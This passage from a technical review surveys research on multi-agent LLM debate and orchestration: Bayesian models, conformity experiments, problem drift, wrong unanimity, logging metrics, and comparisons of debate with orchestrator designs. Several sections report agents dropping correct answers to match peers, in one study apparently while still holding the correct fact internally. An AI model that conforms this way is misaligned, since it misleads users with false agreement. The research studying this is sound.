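Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that, under certain conditions, a debate is more likely to reach the right answer than a vote over the agents' first answers. This seems to contradict the martingale theorem of Choi and colleagues, according to which discussion does not make the average agent more likely to be right.

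In the model of Hu and colleagues, agents are unsure which underlying idea, or concept, fits the question. For the company's accounts, one agent might see a question about cash flow and another a question about deals with related parties. Each agent has some initial belief in each concept. After reading the other answers, it updates by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a concept ∝ old belief × the probability of each answer if that concept is right, all multiplied together.

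Suppose an agent thinks the right concept and a wrong one are equally likely. Two other agents give short, wrong answers, each 1.5 times as probable under the wrong concept. A third cites the note about the subsidiary and works through the sale price, and this answer is 10 times as probable under the right concept. The odds in favour of the right concept become 10 to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), or about 4.4 to 1, so the agent now thinks the right concept is 82% likely. A vote among the other three would have chosen the wrong answer by two to one.

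The theorem requires the right concept to produce right answers more often than any other concept does, and to fit the question best. No agent may rule it out completely. Once the concept is fixed, the agents' answers must be independent of one another. At least one first answer must also be a "seed", meaning it is more probable under the right concept than under any other.

The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what an answer conveys. Choi and colleagues count every answer equally, while Hu and colleagues let a better argument move an agent further. Hu and colleagues also assume that a seed is present, while the martingale result averages over all possible first rounds, including those in which everyone else is wrong. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) reconcile the theorems in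 much the same way. They conclude that debate is neutral when agents exchange equally informative opinions but can correct errors when one agent's opinion is more informative.

A seed can't guarantee success on any particular question. If the right answer in the example were only twice as probable under the right concept, and each wrong answer three times as probable under the wrong one, the odds would be 9 to 2 against the right concept. The independence condition is also hard to meet. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases, and copies of one model often share such biases.

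Their own experiments gave mixed results. Seven agents debated for up to ten rounds on six tests that involved judging answers or solving problems. Compared with a vote over seven answers, debate scored higher in 15 of 22 model-test pairings, lower in 6 and the same in one. With debate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, gained 0.8 to 4.1 points on all six tests, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.8 points on one of its four tests. The debates could use many times as many answers as the vote, so the higher scores don't show that debate used computation more effectively.

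Zhao and colleagues describe the same idea by adding evidence to Choi and colleagues' counting model. An answer gets one unit of support for each agent that gives it, plus extra units for evidence in its favour. The right answer's share of support then grows only if its share of the extra units is larger than its current share.

For example, suppose agents check the arguments and add four units of evidence, 60% of them for the right answer. If one of four agents started with the right answer, that answer's share rises from 25% to (1 + 2.4) / 8 = 42.5%. If three of the four did, its share falls from 75% to (3 + 2.4) / 8 = 67.5%. Mediocre checking can therefore recover outvoted answers on hard questions but weaken support for the right answer on easy ones.

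Zhao and colleagues tested whether real agents respond to evidence, using saved debates in which some agents were right and others wrong. They kept the question and candidate answers fixed and changed only the messages that one agent received. In the most informative experiment, they removed every mention of the answer from a correct argument and from a wrong one of equal length. On both benchmarks, both models gave the right answer odds that were on average at least seven times higher after the correct argument than after the wrong one, so the agents were doing more than counting how many others supported each answer.

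The experiment also compared another agent's full correct response with short messages supporting the right answer. On the graduate science questions, the full response had about the same effect as two short messages, and on general knowledge it had more effect than three. If one agent in a four-agent debate has the right answer and the other three share a wrong one, the right answer is two votes behind, so an effect of that size could sometimes close the gap. But the three wrong agents will also present arguments, and the experiment did not directly measure how a full correct response fares against them.

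### Recognizing the right answer

Agents are most likely to recognize a right answer when they can check it. Any agent can find a wrong sum in a school maths problem by repeating the step, but two readings of an everyday situation may both seem plausible. An agent can check a program by running it. AgentVerse does this, and with GPT-4o-mini it solved 85.6% of the problems in one programming test, compared with 78.0% for a single step-by-step answer. On a second test it did worse than the single answer, scoring 58.9% compared with 62.3%. Zhang and colleagues point out that running code is arguably not part of debate, and a single agent with the same tool might have done as well.

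When no such check is available, an agent's confidence can help. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the lowest probability in the final answer is a simple measure of confidence. Yoa and colleagues compared this measure with accuracy on 2,000 answers to competition maths problems. Answers were right 85.5% of the time when the lowest probability was at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when it was below 0.5.

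These figures could serve as weights in a vote. For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An agent that is right 85.5% of the time would get a weight of 1.77, and one that is right 50.9% of the time would get 0.04, so one confident agent would outweigh two doubtful ones. The benefit is smaller if models are confident about the same mistakes, which may be why confidence weighting added only half a point to the vote in Kota's prediction-market test.

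A third approach is to keep the majority vote but overturn it in selected cases. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. After two exchanges, the agents were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these, about a quarter. Overturning the majority in exactly those 175 cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

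But the majority is right far more often than the lone agent, and each wrong reversal cancels a correct one.

| Rule | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

Minority Sentinel is a small statistical model trained on debates with known answers. It uses 22 features of each debate, such as whether the lone agent held its position throughout, whether it introduced new arguments and how often the others endorsed its reasoning. Eight of the features come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments. The most useful were the counts of endorsements for each side. If the lone agent's reasoning is endorsed almost as often as the majority's, the majority is less trustworthy than the two-to-one vote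 suggests.

As a judge, GPT-4o recovered more right answers than Minority Sentinel but caused far more damage. He et al. think it misses the same kinds of errors as the debaters. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a stronger judge might do better.

Minority Sentinel worked best on school maths, where all 11 of its reversals were correct. On common-sense questions, three of its five reversals were correct. This fits the idea that a minority answer is easier to trust when its steps can be checked.

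The gain of 1.7 points is probably too optimistic, because He et al. chose a separate cut-off for each of the six tests using the same predictions they then scored. With one cut-off for all the tests, the best gain was 1.1 points, and they also chose that cut-off after seeing the results. To train such a rule, a team would also need a few hundred of its own disputed questions with known answers.

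## How debates go wrong and how to notice

A failing debate can look much like a working one. In both, agents read each other's answers, some change their own, and the group agrees. To tell the two apart, a builder has to know which answers the agents abandoned and why.

### Giving up a right answer to match the group

An agent conforms when it drops its answer because the others disagree, without finding a mistake in its own work. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) calls this sycophancy and describes agents that put harmony ahead of accuracy.

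In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) measured conformity with a version of Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people often agreed with a unanimous group that was plainly wrong. An agent first answered a question, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. If it was right, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. The small model Qwen3.5-4B switched to the peers' answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, the larger Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama 3.1 8B 90%. With a single peer, no model switched more than 10% of the time.

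Some of the agents that gave in still had the relevant fact available. Ni and Zou searched the models' internal activity for Spain, the unspoken middle step, as the agents answered Rome. In three of the four models, they found it clearly more often than an unrelated name. That doesn't prove the agents privately believed their first answer, since the question alone points to Spain. The test is also harsher than most debates, where one right agent seldom faces three that share a wrong answer.

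Conformity matters most when only a few agents are right, because the others need to hear the objection. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared what agents told the group with what they answered in a private query. Their model of a discussion uses three rates:

- The withholding rate, *c*, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
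- The internalization rate, *a*, is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- The net correction rate, *γ*, is how much more often visible disagreement moves agents from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the number of agents with the right answer by about

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The right answer spreads only if *c*, the share of objections that agents withhold, is below *γ* / (*γ* + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. The minority with the right answer then grows by 16% a round if agents withhold 40% of their objections, and shrinks by 17% a round if they withhold 70%.

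Mansuri and colleagues tested nine AI models on a task in which each agent held different clues. As the model predicts, discussion helped less the further withholding rose above the threshold. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks. However, the agents could post only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so the measured rates may not apply to debates where agents make full arguments.

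Conformity is sometimes visible in the transcript. In one example from *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), GPT-4o-mini correctly chose "theater" as another use for a concert hall. After reading two other agents' answers, it switched to "university building", though it had found nothing wrong with its first answer and still called theater "a strong candidate". When the transcript doesn't make conformity clear, a builder can ask the agent the same question privately and compare that answer with the one it gave in the debate.

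### Yielding to a wrong argument

An agent can also change its answer because a peer's mistaken reasoning looks sound. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the right answer as its own earlier answer, then showed it a wrong answer from one peer. They varied only what the peer wrote in support. The table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
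|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A confident claim made a clear difference only to Qwen3-Plus, but plausible reasoning was the most persuasive message for all three models. These rates are higher than a builder should expect in practice, because Hao and colleagues chose cases where GPT-4o seemed likely to give in. The more persuasive messages were also longer.

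When an agent abandons a correct answer after reading other agents' solutions, its new answer usually contains a specific false step. In an example from Wynn and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was asked how much more likely a six-sided die is to land above 3 than to land on even numbers twice in a row. It correctly subtracted 25% from 50%. After reading the other agents' solutions, it put the chance of a second even number at one in three, as if the die couldn't show the same number twice, and answered 33.33%. A program or a separate agent that checks only the changed step could catch this error.

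### Weaker debaters

Wynn and colleagues tested groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. For six of their ten groups, the table compares a majority vote over the first answers with a majority vote after two debate rounds.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
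| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| 3 Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

Replacing one of three Llama agents with Mistral roughly doubled the drop in score from debate on every test. Replacing one of three GPT agents made a smaller difference, which could be due to chance. A mixed group can also gain from debate, as one GPT agent and two Llama agents did on two tests. Across all ten groups and three tests, debate lowered the score in 21 of 30 cases, including all ten groups on the common-sense test, where arguments are hard to check.

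In nearly all the groups, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Strong agents gave up right answers after reading weak agents' answers more often than weak agents learned from strong ones. Agents changed their answer most often when no other agent shared it.

Hao and colleagues found a more even balance among five GPT-4o agents, which gave 5,200 answers to questions they had disagreed on. Each agent reconsidered its answer under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. The table lists each change under the first condition that produced it.

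| What produced the change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

More than half of these changes did not require peers, so counting changed answers overstates how much the agents influenced each other. The majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions after the full exchange, the same as when the agents reconsidered alone, but the exchange used 57% more tokens.

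The two studies conflict less than their counts suggest. When agents saw their peers' answers, they changed 20% of their right answers to wrong ones and 19% of their wrong answers to right ones, counting only the answers they kept when they reconsidered alone. On an easier test, where most answers start out right, the same rates would produce far more harmful changes than helpful ones.

### Copying an error that every agent shares

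If A, B and C all overlook the note about the subsidiary, their debate about the company's accounts will end in agreement that nothing is wrong. They agree because they made the same mistake, not because they conformed or were persuaded by a bad argument. Debate can't correct the mistake by spreading the right answer, since none of them has it.

Even when agents disagree, often none of them has the right answer. Hao and colleagues looked at 1,811 wrong answers that agents kept when they reconsidered alone. In 49% of these cases, none of the other four agents had the right answer, and in only 11% did most of them have it. In a separate test, the researchers controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no right peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

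An error that all the agents share leaves no sign in the transcript, which may show them agreeing quickly. A builder can find it only by testing the system on questions with known answers or by checking its answers against something outside the debate, such as the original document.

### Losing the question

Long debates can also drift away from the question. For example, agents asked whether a company's accounts hide a loss may agree that they do, then spend five rounds rewording the warning until it no longer answers the question. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) call this "problem drift" in *Stay Focused*. They had three Llama 3.1 70B agents talk for seven turns on ten kinds of task, although the agents nearly always first agreed within two turns.

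On hard general-knowledge questions, the answer improved after the first turn in 4.0% of the debates and got worse in 8.7%, so accuracy fell by about 4.7 points. In translation, the answer improved in 13% of the debates and got worse in 70%. The translation figures probably exaggerate the harm, because the score measures similarity to a reference text and can fall after a harmless change of wording.

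Eight human experts read excerpts from 170 debates that had drifted. They found a lack of progress in 60, poor feedback in 45, and a lack of clarity, including overanalysis and trivial edits, in 43. In 35, the agents departed from the task or its instructions. These faults are easy to see in a transcript, where agents repeat earlier points, change small details, or stop giving the answer in the required form. A full context window didn't cause the drift, since each agent could see only the previous turn.

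### More agreement, little more accuracy

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how these failures affect the group. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-4-E4B on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety, of which 1,700 had a reference answer. For each question, three copies of one model produced three group decisions:

- The initial vote was the majority of their independent answers.
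- The debate decision was the majority after three rounds of reading one another and revising.
- The reflection decision was the majority after three rounds in which each agent revised alone.

Reflection is the same kind of control as in *The Cost of Consensus*, and it isolates the effect of reading peers.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate compared with initial vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
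| Wrong unanimity, debate compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than the vote with Qwen and Gemma, and its gain with Llama could be chance. Compared with reflection, debate clearly improved accuracy only with Llama, because Llama got worse when it revised alone. But with every model, all three agents ended on the same wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection. With Llama, this happened on 19.2% of questions after debate and 11.8% after reflection.

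These figures cover only questions on which the program could read every agent's answer. Without that restriction, debate seemed to gain about three points, because unreadable answers were most common in round 0 and counted against the vote. Choi and colleagues found a similar problem in earlier tests.

Debate mostly made existing majorities unanimous. When agents started with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama debates ended unanimously on that wrong answer in 76% of cases. After reflection, this happened in 54% of cases for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

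Another experiment suggests that agents often choose their new answer before working through the argument. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages. When an agent later changed its answer in a debate, this early answer already matched the new one 65% of the time with Qwen, 52% with Llama and 49% with Gemma. In reflection, the shares were 22%, 35% and 13%. An agent's explanation for changing its mind is therefore weak evidence that it checked the other side's reasoning.

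All three models are small, and Batra and colleagues used a single debate procedure, so the size of these effects may differ in current flagship models.

### Why agreement means less after a debate

Suppose three independent agents are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. All three are right on 34.3% of questions (0.7³) and all three are wrong on 2.7% (0.3³), so when they all agree, they are right 34.3 / 37.0 = 93% of the time. A majority vote is right only 78% of the time across all questions, so a unanimous answer is more likely to be right than a split one.

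If the agents debate until they agree and always adopt the initial majority's answer, the system's accuracy is still 78%, but every answer is unanimous. Agreement no longer separates safe answers from doubtful ones, so a user who treats a unanimous answer as 93% reliable will be overconfident.

Real debates come close to this. In a longer test by Batra and colleagues, 94% to 99% of the groups that disagreed at the start were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% when agents revised their answers alone. By the same kind of calculation Kohli used, the three debaters were then equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters on these questions, while agents that revised alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

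In Kota's prediction-market debates, agents that converged after disagreeing were right much less often than agents that had agreed from the start. A system that reports its confidence should therefore base it on agreement in round 0.

### What to record

A builder can measure most of these problems with a few hundred questions that have known answers. The log should keep every agent's answer from every round, including round 0, and note any answer the program couldn't read. From that log, the builder can calculate:

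- changes from right to wrong, as a share of the answers that were right
- changes from wrong to right, as a share of the answers that were wrong
- the accuracy of the majority vote after each round
- how often the agents agree before and after the debate
- wrong unanimity before and after the debate

The same agents should also revise alone for the same number of rounds. It helps to have each debater state whether it changed its answer and why, as He and colleagues did, although the stated reason may not be the real one.

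Here is an invented example with three agents and 100 questions, which gives 300 individual answers. In round 0, 210 of them are right.

| | Revising alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed from right to wrong | 10 | 21 |
| Answers changed from wrong to right | 20 | 27 |
| Individual answers right | 210 → 220 | 210 → 216 |
| Questions with a right majority | 74 → 76 | 74 → 72 |
| Questions with all three right | 50 → 58 | 50 → 66 |
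| Questions with all three giving the same wrong answer | 6 → 8 | 6 → 16 |

In the debate column, the majority is right on two fewer questions than before the debate, even though helpful changes outnumber harmful ones, individual accuracy rises by two points, and the agents agree on 82 questions instead of 56. Many lone dissenters joined a majority that was already right, which doesn't change the vote, while some correct majorities broke up.

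Unanimous answers also became less reliable: 50 of 56 were right before the debate (89%), compared with 66 of 82 after it (80%). Agents that revised alone did better than those that debated, both individually and by vote, so this builder should drop the exchange of messages.

The debate made 10% of right answers wrong and corrected 30% of wrong ones. At the same rates, it would lower accuracy on questions easy enough that more than 75% of answers were right before the debate.

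### Remedies that researchers have tested

Tian and colleagues found that hiding votes made agents less likely to follow the first vote cast. Mansuri and colleagues found that instructing agents to answer honestly made them withhold fewer objections and gain more from discussion. When the researchers instead forced agents to state their private answers, only GPT-4o-mini benefited, because the other three models tested were already saying the same thing in public and in private.

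Hiding the debaters' final answers while still sharing their reasoning is less promising. It lowered accuracy in the tests by Kaesberg and colleagues, and most of the debaters' influence on each other remains. Batra and colleagues found that, with Qwen, seeing only a peer's answer typically multiplied the odds that an agent would choose that answer by about 1.8, while seeing the reasoning without the answer multiplied them by about 3.7.

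**Private first answers.** Kaesberg and colleagues raised accuracy by having agents write their own drafts before any discussion. Each agent should also be able to see its first answer during the debate. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its three peers 89% of the time, compared with 8% when the answer was visible.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, reduced the links between agents by training a small program to choose which peers each agent reads in the next round, based on how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. They report better accuracy than existing debate methods with far fewer tokens on maths and question-answering tests. The program also adjusts how random each agent's writing is, so their results don't isolate the effect of fewer links. Choi and colleagues still saw accuracy decline over longer debates in a fixed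 network with few links. Wu and colleagues also warn against passing on only confident answers, because models are often confident when they are wrong.

Stopping a debate early prevents drift and saves tokens. In the twelve-round test by Batra and colleagues, 70% to 90% of debating groups made no further changes after the first exchange. But stopping there can't undo any conformity that occurred during that exchange. For debates that have to continue, Becker and colleagues used a model to detect drift and regenerated the affected turn. This reduced the accuracy lost over seven turns from 4.65 points to 2.59, even though only 15% of the detector's alarms were correct.

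**Prompts for independence.** Telling agents to resist the group also discourages them from accepting good corrections. Hao and colleagues gave such a prompt to the fifth of agents most likely to follow their peers. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful changes fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve. When the researchers used the answer key to pick agents that were right and at high risk of giving in, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points. Wynn and colleagues tried a prompt that rewarded correctness, and it didn't help. Telling agents to resist the group works when something outside the debate can identify which agents are right, such as a program that runs the code or a check against the source document.

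## Debate and orchestration tested on the same tasks

Most experiments compare debate with a vote, or an orchestrator with a single agent. They use different tasks, models and budgets, so their results don't show which of the two designs works better. Two studies each ran both designs on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues tested tool-using agents on practical tasks. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested agents that reason without tools.

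### Six tests with tools

Kim and colleagues published their experiment in December 2025 with four tests and later added two more. The expanded version covers 260 configurations, each with one model working in one of the five arrangements on one test. The models come from OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet families. Every arrangement had the same tools and task instructions.

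In the centralized arrangement, an orchestrator directed three subagents for up to five rounds. In the decentralized one, three agents debated for three rounds and could take up to three steps per round, such as running a search. They could therefore find new evidence during the debate, which agents in most debate experiments can't do.

The table gives average scores, with the relative change from a single agent in brackets. On finance, for example, +80.8% is a rise of 28 percentage points.

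| Test | One agent | Orchestrator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (50 analyst questions) | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) |
| Web research (100 questions) | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) |
| Office tasks (100 tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft (100 tasks) | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) |
| Software repair (20 tasks) | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) |
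| Command-line tasks (20 tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% (−19.2%) | 32.2% (−6.5%) |

Kim and colleagues give no average for debate on the command-line tasks, so the figure here is the mean of the scores they list for each model.

Results depended far more on the task than on whether the agents debated or worked under an orchestrator. Both designs did much better than a single agent on finance and much worse on planning. Debate beat the orchestrator on four of the six tests, by 3 to 5 percentage points. The orchestrator had smaller leads on the other two. It was ahead by about 2 points on finance, and on software repair it succeeded in 91 of 180 attempts, compared with 89 for debate. Averaged over the six tests, a single agent scored 45.5%, debate 46.1% and the orchestrator about 44%.

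The designs differed more when Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web research test. Compared with the same design using only the stronger model, mixed debates scored an average of 2 points higher and mixed orchestrator systems scored 12.6 points lower. Within each model family, mixed orchestrator systems scored 2 to 5 points higher when the strong model was used for the subagents rather than the orchestrator.

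### Why finance gained and planning lost

Kim and colleagues compared the logs of individual runs. On a finance question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company's regulatory filings, and spent its remaining turns following one lead after another without covering enough of the topic. The orchestrator gave news and regulation to one subagent, the filings to a second and the effect on the company's operations to a third. The subagents worked in parallel, and each could search its area in more depth.

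One of the planning tasks was to make a diorite wall. In three turns, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The orchestrator assigned the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent can already see the inventory. Only the third subagent therefore had useful work to do, and the other two added messages to a task that was nearly finished.

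These examples explain the orchestrator's results better than debate's. The debaters had no assigned areas, yet they gained almost as much on finance. Agents that worked independently and never communicated gained 57%, so about 70% of the orchestrator's gain didn't require coordination during the work. Extra searching may account for much of their gain.

The multi-agent systems could search more than the single agent. Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but other figures in the paper don't fit this. A single agent could take 10 steps, three debaters 27 in total, and three subagents 45 in total. In practice, the single agent used 7.2 turns on average, the debate 26.1 and the orchestrator system 27.7. The single agent also had about three times as many successes per token as either multi-agent design. Since average accuracy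 was similar, both designs must have used about three times as many tokens.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine multi-agent studies, gives a rule for interpreting such unequal comparisons. A team's win is evidence for its design only if the single agent used at least as many resources, and a team's loss is evidence against its design if the single agent used no more. By this rule, the planning result is strong evidence against both designs, because they lost despite having more turns. The finance result is weaker evidence in their favour, because a single agent with 27 or 45 steps might have matched them.

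### Overhead and errors

Debate and orchestration take about the same number of turns. Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as the percentage of extra turns a system takes compared with a single agent. Debate took 26.1 turns compared with 7.2 for a single agent, an overhead of 263%. The orchestrator's overhead was 285%.

Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" factor, which estimates from the logs how much extra work results from coordination failures, with a single agent set at 1. The factor is 4.4 for the orchestrator, 7.8 for debate and 17.2 for independent agents. In a January 2026 summary for Google, they explain that the orchestrator's figure is lower because every report passes through it, so it can catch a mistake before the final answer. Their error counts partly support this. Contradictions occurred in 9.1% of cases with an orchestrator and 11.5% in debate,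 and omissions of needed information in 8.3% and 11.2%. But accumulated arithmetic errors were equally common in both, at 18.3%.

Averaged over the six tests, debate failed on about 54% of tasks and the orchestrator on about 56%, close to the single agent's 54.5%, while independent agents failed on about 63%. Debate's error amplification factor of 7.8 doesn't mean that it gave 7.8 times as many wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to predict scores, error amplification had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools, but it had a modest negative effect in combination with the single-agent score. They used one amplification figure per arrangement for all six tests, so the equation can't show whether errors spread more on some tasks than on others. The gap between the orchestrator's 4.4 and debate's 7.8 is therefore a poor reason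 to choose an orchestrator, especially as debate scored higher on most of the tests.

### The 45% threshold

The study is best known for the rule of thumb that adding agents helps when a single agent scores below about 45% on a task and hurts when it scores above that. This is plausible because a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

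The number comes from the fitted equation. In its standardized units, the direct effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *s*,

where *s* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression is zero when *s* = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. Below that point more agents raise the predicted score, and above it they lower it.

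Both coefficients are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 coefficient were exact, the threshold could lie between 0.31 standard deviations below the average score and 0.66 above it. The 0.236 coefficient has an uncorrected p-value of 0.004. This rises to 0.105 after a correction for all the results coming from only six tests, and to 0.084 after a separate correction for examining 19 coefficients at once. Both corrected values are above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

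Kim and colleagues still call the threshold their most robust finding and say that it holds after both corrections. But the p-values they cite are for a different coefficient. That coefficient shows that systems of every kind score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, which does not establish when to add agents.

They also checked the rule on software repair and command-line tasks, where it correctly predicted a gain or a loss in 15 of 16 model-test pairings. The check compared the single agent with whichever of the four multi-agent arrangements scored highest, but a builder has to pick an arrangement before seeing the scores. The next table counts how often each design did better than, the same as or worse than one agent across all nine models listed on these tests.

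| One agent's score | Orchestrator: better / same / worse | Debate: better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% (9 pairings) | 5 / 2 / 2 | 5 / 2 / 2 |
| 45% or above (9 pairings) | 0 / 0 / 9 | 1 / 1 / 7 |

The rule predicted losses well but gains much less reliably. Chance also makes it look better than it is. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so some single agents scored below 45% through bad luck and would tend to do better on a second try, with or without a team. Yang and Shi (2026) prove in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that this effect can make the benefit of a team appear to shrink as the single-agent score rises, even when the true benefit is constant.

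Yang and Shi then tested the rule on customer service conversations. Their orchestrator talked to a simulated customer, while one subagent handled the database and another gave advice on company policy. In ten pairings of a model with a type of service, the single agent scored clearly above 45%, and the orchestrator system did worse in all ten, as the rule predicted. In two other pairings the single agent scored clearly below 45%, at 32.7% and 34.0%, so the rule predicted a gain, but the orchestrator system lost by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on tokens, the orchestrator system matched the single agent in one of these two pairings by using 5.5 times as many tokens, and still lost by 10 points in the other. The rule was right in 10 of the 12 pairings, while always choosing the single agent would have been right in all 12.

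However, this orchestrator planned without seeing the tool definitions. When the orchestrator ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only a quarter of the time. A better orchestrator might have improved results instead of worsening them. Yang and Shi did not test debate, which is hard to fit into a conversation with one customer.

### Predictions and inconsistencies

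The full equation of Kim and colleagues has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in scores that were not used to fit it. A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The measures of overhead, redundancy and error amplification therefore add very little predictive power.

Kim and colleagues also report that the equation picks the best arrangement for 87% of configurations held back from the fitting. It did worse with three newer models on web research:

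| Model | One agent | Orchestrator | Debate | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The equation selected the hybrid arrangement for all three, but that arrangement was never the best. Debate and the orchestrator both beat the single agent every time, so extra agents still helped with the stronger models.

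The number of tools is not a reliable guide either. Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination suffers most on tasks with many tools, yet debate gained on the office test, which has 16 tools. The orchestrator lost 19% on the command-line test, and they suggest this was because the test has only two tools.

In several places the discussion contradicts the results. It gives debate's planning score as 28.2%, but that is the orchestrator's score. It also describes debate as having higher overhead than the orchestrator, although the measured overhead is lower. According to a chart caption, pairing a weak Claude orchestrator with strong Claude subagents beat an all-strong system by 31%, but a table shows the pairing one point behind. The scores in the main comparison are more trustworthy, because those for the two small tests can be recalculated from the individual models' results. Any claim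 in the text is worth checking against these scores.

The single agents may also have been weak by current standards. Debate with GPT-5 scored about 50% on the web research test, while Jwalapuram and colleagues scored 83.9% on the same test using a majority vote with the same model. The two studies set up the test differently, but such a large gap suggests that Kim and colleagues gave their agents too few steps to do their best. Nearly all the models date from 2025, and newer ones can work for much longer on their own.

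### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela gave every design the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while reasoning, not counting the prompt or the final answer. They used two sets of questions that require several facts in a chain. For example, to find the birthplace of the founder of the company that built a bridge, an agent has to identify the company, then the founder, then the birthplace.

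They compared these designs, among others:

- One agent spends the whole budget on a single answer.
- In the sequential design, a planner lists the steps in order. A different agent does each step and passes its result to the next.
- In the parallel design, which is closest to an orchestrator with subagents, a planner writes independent subtasks. Several agents do them at the same time, and a final agent combines the results.
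- In the debate, two agents answer separately, each criticizes and improves on the other's answer, and a judge picks one of the two results.

The table shows average accuracy across both question sets and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

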